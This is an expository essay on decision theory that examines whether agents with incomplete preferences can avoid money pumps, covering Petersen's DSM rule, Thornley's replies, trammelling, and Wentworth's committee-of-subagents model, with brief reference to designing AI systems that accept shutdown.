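Condition (a) uses strong maximality, which eliminates inferior options and anything tied with them. Bradley (2015) proved in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that this rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. DSM therefore does not need transitivity, which Thornley's proof requires.

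Condition (b) has to cover plans that the agent could have followed earlier but no longer can. At node 2 of the souring pump, the agent can't rank B against A−, so both satisfy (a). A− fails (b) because the agent could have kept A at node 1. Condition (b) acts as a partial tie-breaker among plans that already satisfy (a), so it never makes the agent act against a preference.

### Three ways of carrying out a plan

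Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan when it can change its mind later. Suppose someone most wants to have one drink and go home, would rather stay in than be out all night, and knows that after one drink they will want to stay out.

- A naive chooser picks the best plan available now and starts on it, without asking whether they will finish it. They go out for one drink and stay all night.
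- A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and considers only plans that they would carry out. They stay in.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even when they would now prefer to do something else. They have one drink and go home.

The drinker's preferences change during the evening, and Petersen's theorems about uncertainty exclude such changes. But the three approaches can also differ when an agent's preferences stay the same, so Petersen examines each separately.

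| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strong maximality, one step at a time | certainty, Suzumura consistency | no forcing money pump works |
| 2 | DSM, naively | certainty | the agent's verdicts on plans stay the same as it moves through the tree |
| 3 | DSM, naively | uncertainty, Material Planning, Preference Stability, Plan-Independent Probabilities | the same as Proposition 2 |
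| 4 | strong maximality with backward induction | Suzumura consistency | the agent may still end up with a dominated outcome |
| 5 | DSM with backward induction | certainty, Suzumura consistency | the agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | DSM with backward induction | uncertainty, Material Planning, Preference Stability | the same as Proposition 2 |

#### Naive choice

Proposition 1 holds without DSM or foresight. To force an agent from A to A− through some option Y, an exploiter needs the agent to prefer Y to A and A− to Y. Since the agent also prefers A to A−, its preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency excludes. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson, whose money pump for completeness uses the precautionary rule to compel the agent. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares A− with the A it already has, and so refuses A−.

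Such an agent can still end up with a loss that its preferences permit but do not require. Proposition 2 addresses this by showing that when the agent moves to a new node, any plan that leads there is permissible at the new node if and only if it was permissible at the previous one. A naive DSM agent can therefore reach all and only the outcomes that are strongly maximal in the whole tree, so it is opportunistic and therefore invulnerable.

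Petersen admits that this is unsurprising when the agent knows everything in advance. Proposition 3 extends the result to trees with chance nodes, and needs three more assumptions:

- **Material Planning.** A plan specifies what to do after each possible event. Its value is the average of the values of those continuations, weighted by the probabilities of the events. An agent with gaps calculates this separately for each function in its set and prefers one plan to another when the functions agree.
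- **Preference Stability.** The agent doesn't change its preferences between plans just because it has moved to another node.
- **Plan-Independent Probabilities.** The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The last assumption holds for the weather but can fail when someone is predicting the agent. In transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, a predictor decides whether to put money in a box by forecasting what the agent will do after looking inside, so the chance of finding money depends on the agent's plan. A naive agent with complete preferences needs the same assumption, so the restriction isn't caused by incomplete preferences.

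#### Backward induction with gaps

Sophisticated choice normally uses backward induction, which fails if the agent has a gap or a tie at a later node. In 1995, Rabinowicz proposed a splitting procedure for these cases. The agent solves the problem once for each option it might choose at that node, assuming that it will choose that option. It then compares the solutions.

In the sweetening pump, the agent first assumes it would keep B at node 2, which makes both A and B acceptable. It then assumes it would take A+, which makes swapping twice better than keeping A. Comparing the solutions rules out A, so the agent makes the first swap. The veto-rule agent did not rule out A because it predicted it would keep B.

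Proposition 4 shows that splitting isn't enough if the agent chooses by strong maximality alone. In the souring pump, strong maximality permits A and B from {A, B, A−}. Once the agent has swapped A for B, it faces only {B, A−}, and the rule permits both. The agent may have swapped because it planned to keep B, but it can now take A− without violating the rule. Backward induction compares the options at each node separately, and because strong maximality violates Set Expansion, it can permit an option at a node that it rules out in the tree as a whole.

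DSM removes the discrepancy because condition (b) makes the agent consider the earlier comparison with A when choosing at node 2. Proposition 5 shows that backward induction with DSM and splitting always reaches a strongly maximal outcome when the agent knows the tree. Proposition 6 extends the consistency result to uncertainty without requiring Plan-Independent Probabilities, so it covers problems such as the sequential transparent Newcomb problem devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus.

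#### Resolute choice

Petersen doesn't prove a separate theorem for resolute agents, because by definition they never carry out a plan that was suboptimal when they chose it. The usual objection to resolute choice is that the agent may have to act against its present preferences, as the candidate with cyclic preferences would if she resolved to refuse every offer. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences doesn't have this problem in the completeness pumps, because its plan only has to settle choices that its preferences leave open.

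Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, gaps in preferences can conflict with dynamic consistency even in mundane problems where the agent's preferences never change. The paper assumes transitivity and characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for agents with gaps. This usefully adds to the six propositions, which show that DSM is sufficient for invulnerability but leave open whether a looser rule would also be sufficient.

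### Should past refusals matter?

DSM violates Decision-Tree Separability. Two agents with the same preferences may both face a choice between B and A−, and DSM may permit A− for one and forbid it for the other because only the second once had A. Gustafsson would object that A is no longer available to either of them, so it can't affect which choice is rational.

In his account of sophisticated choice, Rabinowicz holds that an agent should follow its plan as long as it has no "positive reason for deviation". An agent that swapped the egg for the album, and planned to keep the album, has no such reason at node 2, since it doesn't prefer A− to B. Following the plan goes against none of its present preferences and prevents a loss it could foresee.

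This won't persuade someone who already accepts separability. If only the remaining options count, the agent has no more reason to follow its plan than to abandon it. But they must then defend the claim that an agent has no reason to avoid a loss even when it could do so by remembering what it gave up, without acting against any preference. That is a strong claim, and it is hard to see why an agent that cares about its outcomes should accept it.

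### What if the agent doesn't know which offers will come?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued jointly with David Lorell that agents with gaps in their preferences play dominated strategies. He objects that the Caprice Rule requires too much knowledge, because an agent that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will be able to make. If it is offered B for A, it may not know whether anyone will later offer A+ for B.

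Thornley answers by including the uncertainty in the tree. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will offer A+ after it has swapped A for B. It can work out the probability p that it would accept such an offer. Swapping is then a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B with probability 1 − 0.5p. The agent swaps if it prefers this lottery to A, and keeps A if it prefers A. If it has no preference between them, it can do either without choosing a lottery that it likes less than another.

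In the money–leisure example, suppose the agent would certainly accept A+ (p = 1):

| Option | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 4 | 6 |
| Swap, with a 50% chance of an offer of A+ | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Swap, with an 80% chance of an offer of A+ | 4.72 | 6.08 |

If the later offer has a 50% chance of coming, the agent can't rank swapping against keeping A, so it may do either. At 80%, swapping is better at every weight and the rule requires it. The threshold is about 77%, so a later offer can affect the agent's choice without being certain.

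The agent may still keep A at 50% and then discover that the offer of A+ would have come. One critic argued that keeping A is therefore dominated. Taking B, and then A+ if possible, gives a better result when the offer comes, and a result that is no worse than A when it doesn't. Thornley replies that B is "no worse" than A only in the sense that the agent can't rank them. If that were enough for a preference, a coin toss would produce a cycle. Let L be a gamble that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails, and let M be one that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails. Then:

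1. The agent would have to prefer B to L, because B is better than B− and it can't rank B against A+.
2. It would have to prefer L to A, because A+ is better than A and it can't rank B− against A.
3. It would have to prefer A to M, because A is better than A− and it can't rank A against B+.
4. It would have to prefer M to B, because B+ is better than B and it can't rank A− against B.

The critic's principle would therefore make an agent with gaps in its preferences exploitable, by making those preferences cyclic. Thornley's reply is convincing, but it shows that invulnerability is a weaker guarantee under uncertainty than it may sound. The agent never chooses a plan it likes less than another available plan, but it can end up with A when another plan would have turned out to give it A+.

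Wentworth also suspects that small decision trees are misleading because they implicitly give most possible trades a probability of zero. He expects the counterexamples to matter much less in a world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen replies in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the theorems make no assumptions about the size or complexity of the tree. They apply whenever some decision tree accurately represents the agent's problem and the agent follows the right rule in that tree. This answers the objection to the theorems, but an agent in a complicated world may still struggle to build such a tree.

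### What if the agent looks only one step ahead?

An agent that doesn't plan can't apply the Caprice Rule to the sweetening pump. It sees a choice between A and B, may choose A, and never learns that B would have led to A+. Real agents are sometimes short-sighted, so they might seem to have good reason to get rid of their preferential gaps.

Thornley replies that if the agent sees the later offer coming, it can follow the rule and avoid the loss. If it doesn't, the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know that it has lost anything. Thornley doubts that this second case counts as a dominated strategy. Someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won has made a similar mistake, and we wouldn't usually blame their preferences. This reply is a particular problem for money-pump arguments, since *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the agent know in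 advance what decisions it will face.

Someone else might notice the loss, however. A designer who can see ahead could fill in a short-sighted agent's gaps before putting it to work, and evolution or a training process could have a similar effect. Thornley accepts this possibility but questions how much it would help. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face two pumps. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, and in the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it makes the wrong first choice with probability

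0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Making it always choose A, or always choose B, doesn't reduce the risk.

If the first pump has a 60% chance and the second 40%, always choosing B reduces the risk of loss to 40%, so short-sighted agents can sometimes benefit from having the gaps in their preferences filled. But an agent that could see which pump it was in and followed the Caprice Rule would avoid the loss every time and keep its gaps. Designers therefore have little reason to give an agent complete preferences if they can give it foresight instead, though they may have some reason if they can't.

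### Where invulnerability stops

Wentworth's agent could assign a probability to a later offer. An agent may also fail to consider an offer at all, so its tree omits it, which Petersen calls unawareness. In the sweetening pump, an unaware agent believes that swapping leads only to B, so DSM lets it keep A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* points out that an agent indifferent between A and B would also choose arbitrarily and might regret it just as much. The agent's ignorance explains the mistake in both cases.

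When the decision tree grows unexpectedly, an agent with incomplete, intransitive preferences can miss a best outcome that was available from the start, even if the new options are no better than the old ones. Petersen therefore adds transitivity and extends the rule so that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it knew it could have had earlier. With this rule, called Global-DSM, the agent does as well as its knowledge allowed. Petersen doesn't analyze cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events, so the guarantee is incomplete for the situations real agents are most often in.

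An unforeseen offer is less dangerous when it is a souring, meaning a worse version of something the agent already had. Suppose an agent swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further trades, and is then offered the egg minus a dollar. It can refuse without any foresight, as long as it remembers that it had the egg. Memory can't stop it from missing an unforeseen sweetening, because that is a failure of foresight.

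An agent that forgets its refusals loses even this protection, because at node 2 its preferences alone permit A−. But it doesn't need a complete record. If it has turned down both X and Y and prefers X to Y, it can forget Y, since transitivity makes anything worse than Y also worse than X. An agent with no memory can use Mandler's rule of keeping the status quo, which only requires it to know what it has now. It will then avoid sure losses but forgo some sure gains.

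Petersen's theorems also don't cover how much computation it takes to find a permissible plan. If an agent can accept or refuse each of thirty offers in a row, there are more than a billion possible sequences of choices. An agent with a single utility function can work backwards and record one number at each node, the value of the best result it can reach from there. An agent with gaps in its preferences may have to record every reachable result that no other beats, and that list can become very long in a problem with many kinds of goods. If the agent shortens the list to save time, it may discard the only result that would have shown its chosen plan to be dominated.

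## Whether repeated choice makes the agent act like a utility maximiser

Both DSM and Thornley's policy protect an agent from exploitation by making it take account of the options it has turned down. Each refusal can settle a later choice that the agent's preferences had left open, so after enough refusals the agent might behave as though its preferences were complete.

Suppose an agent can take A+ or B on Monday, and takes B. On Tuesday it can swap B for A. It can't rank A and B, so if it had faced only Tuesday's choice, it could have chosen either. But it has already turned down A+, which it prefers to A, so under Thornley's policy it keeps B. Someone who saw only Tuesday's choice might conclude that the agent prefers B to A.

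Trammelling occurs when repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options until the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, this would be worrying because complete preferences and optimal choice resemble the kind of goal pursuit that rules out Thornley's approach to building AI systems that willingly shut down.

In the money–leisure example, two choices seem to remove most of the agent's indecision. The agent starts out undecided among all weights on money from 0.4 to 0.6. It gives up a job worth 14 units of money, (14, 0), for B, which is worth 10 units of leisure, (0, 10). Later it gives up B for (14.5, 0). A utility maximiser would make both choices only if its weight on money were between about 0.408 and 0.417.

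But the agent hasn't adopted that narrow range. If it now has to choose between (28, 0) and (0, 20), it can still take the first job, even though the second scores higher at every weight strictly inside the range, because it has never turned down anything better than either. Under Thornley's policy, the agent compares new offers with those it has refused, and isn't committed to a rate of exchange between money and leisure.

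### When the agent sees the choices coming

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows its decision tree, or can assign probabilities to whatever it doesn't know. They rely on Bradley's distinction between permitted, mandatory and actual choices. When an agent is permitted to take either of two options, taking one doesn't make the other impermissible.

If the agent knew on Monday about Tuesday's offer, its plans could end in A+, A or B. DSM ruled out A from the start, because A+ was available and better. The agent was free to choose either A+ or B, and it chose B. Keeping B on Tuesday carries out that choice and doesn't make the agent act as if it had gained a preference between them.

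Petersen and Chen compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule has picked one arbitrarily and started walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but that doesn't mean it preferred that one all along.

The argument also covers uncertainty, because a plan specifies what to do after each possible event. Uncertainty can even loosen the constraint. Suppose the agent thinks on Monday that Tuesday's offer has a 30% chance of coming, and considers taking B and then accepting A if it can:

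| Plan | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Take A+ | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Take B and keep it | 6 | 4 |
| Take B, accept A if offered (30% chance) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Take B, accept A if offered (90% chance) | 4.2 | 5.8 |

At 30%, the agent can't rank this plan against the first two, so DSM permits it, and the agent may end up with A after turning down A+. At 90%, A+ is better at both weights, and DSM rules the plan out. In both cases, the agent reaches the same verdict on Tuesday as on Monday.

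Petersen acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument, not a theorem. Its conclusion depends on counting an option as lost only if it was permissible when the agent first considered the whole tree. Critics dispute that definition, but the argument is hard to fault if one accepts it, because Petersen has already proved that a DSM agent's verdicts on its plans don't change as it moves through the tree.

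### When new options appear

The argument doesn't apply if the agent never considered that Tuesday's offer might come. On Monday it thought it was making a final choice between A+ and B. On Tuesday it faces a new choice between A and B, and either would be permissible if that choice were taken separately. But Global-DSM, the extended rule for unforeseen options, forbids A because the agent knew it could have had A+. Petersen accepts that one could see this restriction as trammelling.

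Repeated choice makes the agent act like a utility maximiser only if the decision tree grows to include new outcomes. Suppose the agent sees a choice between A and B, takes B, and then discovers that it can still swap B for A. Both outcomes were available and permissible at the start, so both remain permissible. Petersen proves this in general for trees without chance nodes. The proof uses property alpha, which keeps permissible options permissible when a menu shrinks. The property applies here because an agent that discovers only new routes to old outcomes never faces a larger menu than the one it started with.

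For new outcomes, Petersen proves that choice stays arbitrary among the available options if the agent can't rank any of them against each other and prefers no other outcome to any of them. This includes outcomes the agent hasn't yet come across. A past refusal can rule out an option only if the agent prefers the refused outcome to it, so no history of refusals can rule out any of these options.

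To work out how often this condition holds, Petersen sorts outcomes into comparability classes. The agent can rank two outcomes if they are in the same class, but not otherwise. The best outcome in each class satisfies the condition, so there are at least as many permanently open options as classes.

Suppose an agent collects vouchers for three shops, in whole dollars up to $5 at the first, $8 at the second and $3 at the third. It prefers a larger voucher to a smaller one for the same shop, but doesn't rank vouchers for different shops. There are 16 vouchers and 79 pairs that the agent can't rank (5×8 + 5×3 + 8×3). Whenever the largest vouchers for each shop ($5, $8 and $3) are all on offer, the agent may choose any of them, whatever it has turned down before.

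The theorem protects only 3 of the 79 gaps. If the agent turns down the $5 voucher for the first shop and takes a $1 voucher for the second, it must from then on refuse every first-shop voucher worth less than $5, even in exchange for that $1 voucher. Petersen describes the result as an upper bound, set by the number of classes, on how far the agent can complete its preferences. This is correct, but the guarantee covers only the best options in each class, which an agent may rarely be offered. If there is no largest voucher, the class has no best option and the guarantee protects nothing in it.

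The result also assumes that comparability is transitive, which is false of most ordinary gaps. In the money–leisure example, the agent can rank A against (15, 0), because one job pays more, and (15, 0) against B, because (15, 0) is at least as good at every weight. But it can't rank A against B. The egg and the album have the same structure if an extra million dollars would settle the choice. Such options don't fall into separate classes, so the count of classes doesn't apply. The more basic result still applies, but it doesn't preserve the gap between A and B, because the agent prefers (15, 0) to both.

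The bound is therefore most useful for an agent whose preference gaps can't be closed by any improvement to an option. Someone could design such an agent, but few people seem to have gaps like that.

### Permitted choices and observed behaviour

Wentworth's main objection concerns the case that Petersen and Chen consider safe. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he describes a DSM agent as choosing one of its permissible plans at the start and then behaving as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, trammelling still happens under DSM, but all of it happens at the start. He compares Petersen's argument to saying that an agent's preferences will become complete, but that this isn't trammelling because nobody knows in advance which complete preferences it will have. He is interested in building AI systems that people can shut down, and for that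 purpose he cares about what the agent does rather than what it was once permitted to do.

Petersen replies that we can't tell from the agent's choice what it would do if we offered it the same menu again. From {A, A+, B} it might take B. If that meant it preferred B to A+, it would take B every time, but next time it might take A+. The agent isn't indifferent between A+ and B either, since it might take A+ even from {A+, B, B+}.

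One might answer that if the agent foresees the second offer, both choices belong to one tree, and it settles them together at the start. Petersen has an example that covers this. An agent first chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both of the things it chooses. Assume that it compares pairs item by item. It won't choose A and then B, because B+ and A+ together are better. The other three pairs are permissible:

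1. A and A+
2. B+ and A+
3. B+ and B

A utility maximiser that valued each item separately and added up the values could be willing to choose any of these pairs only if all three had the same total. The first two totals are equal only if u(A) = u(B+), and the last two only if u(A+) = u(B). But each sweetened item must have a higher utility than the plain one. If A has the same utility as B+, then A+ has a higher utility than B+, and therefore a higher one than B, so A+ and B can't have the same utility as well.

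This shows that no single utility function over the items predicts everything the agent might do. But Wentworth can still explain whatever it actually does. If it takes B+ and then B, it looks like an agent that prefers the album to the egg. One can also assign utilities to whole pairs, with the three permissible pairs tied at the top. Thornley agrees that any one decision tree allows a similar reading. Such a fit is only weak evidence of utility maximisation, though, because a utility function over complete histories can fit any behaviour. Petersen is right that the gaps matter for prediction. Another commenter on the post argued that they matter less for design, because if complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, one might as well build an agent that has them.

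Wentworth later put his question in a form that better separates the two kinds of agent. Would the agent's behaviour show a gap if we offered it chances to pay for changes? Suppose we observe that it:

- won't pay a cent to swap A for B,
- won't pay a cent to swap B for A+,
- will pay 50 cents to swap A for A+.

For an agent that values everything in money, the first refusal means that B is worth at most a cent more than A, and the second means that A+ is worth at most a cent more than B. So A+ is worth at most two cents more than A, and the agent shouldn't pay 50 cents to swap A for A+. An agent that refuses both trades but pays the 50 cents has a gap in its revealed preferences, the ones we infer from what it does.

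DSM alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will refuse to pay to switch between options it can't rank. If it can't rank A against B, it usually can't rank A against B minus a cent either, so DSM permits it to pay a cent to swap A for B. Petersen agrees that having several permissible options isn't enough to make an AI system safe to shut down, and Thornley's proposal adds further requirements. In his own results, Petersen detects gaps by checking whether choice remains arbitrary, not whether the agent refuses to pay.

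Another critic objected that DSM can make a *step* mandatory even if it leaves the outcome open. In the single-sweetening pump, the agent has to swap A for B, so it reliably trades between two options it can't rank. Petersen answers that the agent may still finish with B or A+, so neither outcome is mandatory. Both descriptions are correct. The forced step is no loss to an agent that cares only about outcomes, but it may matter a great deal to someone else if B involves, say, a change in who controls the agent.

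Thornley points out that the answer also depends on what we mean by preference. On one definition, an agent prefers B to A if it reliably chooses B over A, so honouring a past refusal creates a preference. A stricter definition also requires the agent to take opportunities to make B more likely. An agent that keeps B because it once turned down A+ may not meet it, because it might never give anything up to raise its chance of getting B instead of A. He adds that trammelling can turn gaps into strict preferences but can't reverse strict preferences the agent already has.

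Petersen has shown that an agent can avoid losses without becoming a utility maximiser. Wentworth asks whether a capable agent would have gaps in its preferences that we could observe. The answer depends on what guides the agent's choices beyond the conditions in the theorems.

### Would the agent mind having its gaps filled?

Trammelling would complete the agent's preferences as a side effect of its choices, but the agent or someone else could also complete them deliberately. *Why Not Subagents* argues that systems with incomplete preferences tend to make contracts or commitments that complete those preferences. Petersen asked for an example in which the agent itself, rather than an imagined committee inside it, strictly prefers such a commitment to what it would have done under DSM. He thinks there can't be one, because a DSM agent already follows a plan that it can't improve on by its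 own standards. A critic replied that the agent may be unable to improve on its plan because the plan already includes the commitment. If the agent can make a commitment that it strictly prefers to its other plans, DSM requires it to do so.

An agent may have no reason either to fill its preferential gaps or to keep them. Suppose an agent would toss a fair coin to choose between jobs A and B. The toss is worth 5 at both w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. Someone offers to change the agent so that it always takes A, which is worth 4 at w = 0.4 and 6 at w = 0.6. The agent can't rank the change against staying as it is. It still can't if the change costs it a unit of money, since A− is worth 3.6 and 5.4. So the agent also has a preferential gap about whether to keep its gap between A and B, and DSM permits it to accept the change, refuse it, or even pay a little for it.

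By contrast, a utility maximiser with the single weight w = 0.4 would object to someone raising the weight to 0.6. It would then choose A instead of B, although by its present standards A is worth 4 and B is worth 6.

The agent with gaps would also lose nothing later, provided that whoever fills them does it properly. If a completion keeps all the agent's strict preferences, its top option on any menu is one to which the agent originally preferred nothing else on the menu, because the completion would have ranked any preferred option higher. The agent would have good reason to refuse a careless change that created a cycle. For example, filling one gap with a preference for A over B and another with a preference for B over A+ would create a cycle, since the agent already prefers A+ to A.

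The agent may also have a reason to refuse if its gaps are unfinished judgements. Suppose it expects to work out whether 0.4 or 0.6 is the right weight before it has to choose a job. If it waits, it can take a job worth 6 by whichever weight it settles on, but if it lets someone fix its choice on A now, it may end up with a job worth 4. This gives it a reason to finish thinking rather than to keep its gaps for good, and an agent that regards its gaps as final doesn't have this reason to refuse.

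A fixed rule for choosing among permissible options could make the agent act like a utility maximiser without changing its preferences. If the rule always follows the same completion of those preferences, the agent obeys DSM and chooses from the start as an agent with complete preferences would. DSM allows the agent to vary its choices but doesn't require it to. Anyone who wants the gaps in the agent's preferences to have a lasting effect on its behaviour therefore has to control how it chooses when its preferences don't decide, and can't count on it to object if someone changes how it makes those choices.

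## Modelling the agent as a committee whose members hold vetoes

An agent that keeps what it has whenever it has no preference between the options behaves much like a committee that can act only by unanimous vote. Wentworth proposed this model in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He claims that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many states, as long as they contain no cycles. Later writers call the committee a vetocracy, a word the political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined for governments in which too many people can block a decision.

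Wentworth's first example is an agent that prefers any topping to a plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. One could assign the pizzas numbers that fit all the agent's strict preferences, with either mushrooms or pepperoni ranked higher. Wentworth objects that this treats the missing preference as one the agent has but we haven't discovered, when some systems do tend to stay in their current state.

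A committee of two can model this tendency. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. Each vetoes any swap that removes its topping, and neither objects to adding one.

### Building the committee

For the egg and the album, the committee also needs two members:

| Option | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 3 | 2 |
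| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

A member approves a change if it doesn't lower that member's utility. Going from A to A+ raises both members' utilities, so it passes. The first member vetoes any move to B, the second vetoes any move away from B, and both veto going from A+ to A. The committee therefore agrees only that A+ is better than A, which is the agent's one strict preference among the three. In the money–leisure example, the weights w = 0.6 and w = 0.4 rank the options the same way these two members do.

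The same method works for any finite set of options. We can extend acyclic preferences to a complete ranking and fill each gap either way. So for every pair the agent can't rank, we give one member a complete ranking that puts the first option above the second, and another member one that puts the second above the first. All the members then share the agent's preferences, and at least two of them disagree about each pair it can't rank.

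This gives at most two members for each gap. Multi-utility theorems give a similar result for lotteries, but here each member needs only a ranking. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent only the order of a member's preferences, not their strength.

*Why Subagents?* counts the agent as preferring X to Z whenever a chain of preferences leads from X down to Z. This definition makes the agent's preferences transitive, which an exact representation requires.

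### How many members are enough?

The order dimension of an agent's preferences is the smallest number of members whose rankings agree on exactly those preferences. Blake, Hodor and colleagues (2025), in *Planarity and dimension I*, trace the idea to a 1941 paper by Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller. It is also the smallest number of coordinates that can represent the options so that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is at least as high on every coordinate. A complete ranking has dimension 1, and the preferences over pizzas have dimension 2.

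Two members can represent many gaps. The agent with 16 vouchers for three shops has 79 gaps, because it can't rank vouchers for different shops. Two members can represent all of these gaps if one ranks every voucher for the first shop above every voucher for the second, and those above every voucher for the third, while the other reverses the order of the shops. If both also prefer larger vouchers within each shop, they agree on exactly the agent's preferences.

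Other preferences need many more members. Dushnik and Miller's standard example, retold with pizzas, shows this. Suppose there are n toppings, where n is at least 3, and the menu has only pizzas with a single topping and pizzas with all the toppings but one. The agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when the first has all the second's toppings and more. So it prefers a pizza missing one topping to a mushroom-only pizza, unless the missing topping is mushroom, in which case it can't rank the two.

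This agent needs n members:

1. For each topping, some member must rank the pizza with only that topping above the pizza with everything else. Otherwise the whole committee would agree on the larger pizza, and there would be no gap.
2. Suppose one member did this for both mushrooms and olives. That member would rank the mushroom pizza above the one without mushrooms. The one without mushrooms has olives, so the member must rank it above the olive pizza.
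3. By the same reasoning, the member would rank the olive pizza above the one without olives, and that one above the mushroom pizza. This is a cycle, so no member can do it for two toppings.

A committee of n members is also enough if each member cares about a different topping. The required number of members therefore grows without limit as toppings are added, and no finite committee is enough for infinitely many toppings.

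No set of options of the same size needs a larger committee than the standard example. *Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets* (2013) cites a theorem by Hiraguchi that for four or more options, the committee needs at most half as many members as there are options. With eight or more options, only the standard examples need that many. According to Blake and colleagues, Robert Dilworth proved in 1950 that the committee also needs at most as many members as there are options in the largest set that the agent can't rank against one another. So two members are enough for the egg and the album, however many versions of the egg we add.

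Preferences can require a large committee even if they don't contain a large standard example. In *On dimension of posets excluding a standard example*, Hodor, Micek and Trotter (2026) study preferences over n options that don't contain even the three-topping case. Using proofs that they credit to OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra, they show that the largest committee needed grows at least about as fast as n^(1/3)/log n and at most about as fast as n^(2/3)·log n. Although it is easy to show that a committee exists, no known method quickly finds the smallest one in every case. Blake and colleagues report that order dimension, the size of the smallest committee, is NP-hard to compute and hard even to approximate.

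### When preferences depend on the past

Wentworth also wants to model agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their present state. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if they came from Washington, but Boston to New York if they came from Philadelphia. If we record only the city they are in, the traveller seems to prefer each city to the other, which is a cycle.

The cycle disappears if we also record the hidden state, meaning anything that an observer doesn't see but that affects later choices. Here that is the city where the trip began. There are now four full states, which two members can rank as follows:

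| Rank | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York, from Washington | Boston, from Philadelphia |
| 2 | Boston, from Washington | New York, from Philadelphia |
| 3 | Boston, from Philadelphia | New York, from Washington |
| 4 | New York, from Philadelphia | Boston, from Washington |

The members agree that New York is better for a trip from Washington and that Boston is better for a trip from Philadelphia. They disagree about every pair of states with different starting points. Wentworth says the traveller can't have a preference between such states, because there is no way to move from one to the other. That is true if a preference is a disposition to choose. But the traveller might well be glad to have started in Washington, so the committee may leave out some of the traveller's judgements.

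Recording the past can require a very large number of states. Suppose an agent dislikes each pizza topping as soon as it has it, and then prefers any topping it hasn't tried. A full state must include the current topping and the set of toppings already tried, so n toppings give n·2^(n−1) states, or 5,120 for ten toppings.

Hidden state also makes it much easier for preferences to count as acyclic. If a state includes the agent's whole history, the agent never returns to the same state, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Suppose an agent soon tires of whatever it has. It pays a cent to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and keeps doing this all day. If we count the number of swaps as part of the state, a committee can represent this agent, although it ends the day with the pizza it started with and less money. This isn't exploitation if the agent values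 variety enough to pay for it, but we can't tell whether it does without knowing what it cares about.

*Why Subagents?* adds hidden state only where the agent's later preferences depend on its past. We therefore can't use hidden state to explain away the cycle in the story about the corrupt dean, because the candidate ranks the three contracts the same way whatever she has already traded. The restriction doesn't rule out that explanation for the agent that keeps changing its pizza, since its tastes do depend on its past.

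Wentworth gives a practical reason to include path dependence. We often expect a system to avoid waste because evolution or competition has removed wasteful ones, and he argues that these pressures usually don't select for or against preferences that depend on the past. So he would use a committee almost anywhere that others would use a single utility function.

### Why a market may have no representative agent

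Wentworth's main example of a system like this is a financial market. Economists often treat a market as one representative agent, a single buyer whose choices match everyone's combined choices. But those combined choices can depend on who holds the wealth, even if tastes and prices stay the same.

Suppose apples and loaves of bread cost $1 each. Ann always spends 80% of her money on apples and the rest on bread, and Ben does the reverse. Together they have $100.

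| | Ann has $75, Ben has $25 | Ann has $25, Ben has $75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 60 apples, 15 loaves | 20 apples, 5 loaves |
| Ben buys | 5 apples, 20 loaves | 15 apples, 60 loaves |
| Total | 65 apples, 35 loaves | 35 apples, 65 loaves |

A single buyer with $100 could have afforded either total both times, so an ordinary utility maximiser would have bought the same one twice. An observer who sees only prices and totals can't explain the change, because it comes from the hidden distribution of wealth, which can depend on the past. For example, Ann might have owned gold when its price rose and sold it before the price fell back.

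Nobody can use this reversal to take goods from Ann and Ben with their consent. Suppose they have bought the first total and someone offers them the second in exchange. Anything else that Ann likes as much as her purchase would cost more than $75, and anything else that Ben likes as much as his would cost more than $25. The second total is worth only $100, so however they divided it, at least one of them would be worse off and would refuse. If they had bought the second total, they would refuse the first for the same reason. The pair keeps whichever total it has, as the agent in Wentworth's example keeps its topping.

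Kirman's *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) explains that the usual assumptions about individual buyers guarantee only that the market's total demand changes smoothly with prices, that the budget balances and that only relative prices matter. They don't prevent the market from choosing x when y was available and later y when x was available.

A representative agent does exist under special conditions. One is that everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Another is that their tastes differ but each person's share of total wealth never changes. For example, if Ann always had three quarters of the money, the pair would buy the same things as one person who spends 65% on apples.

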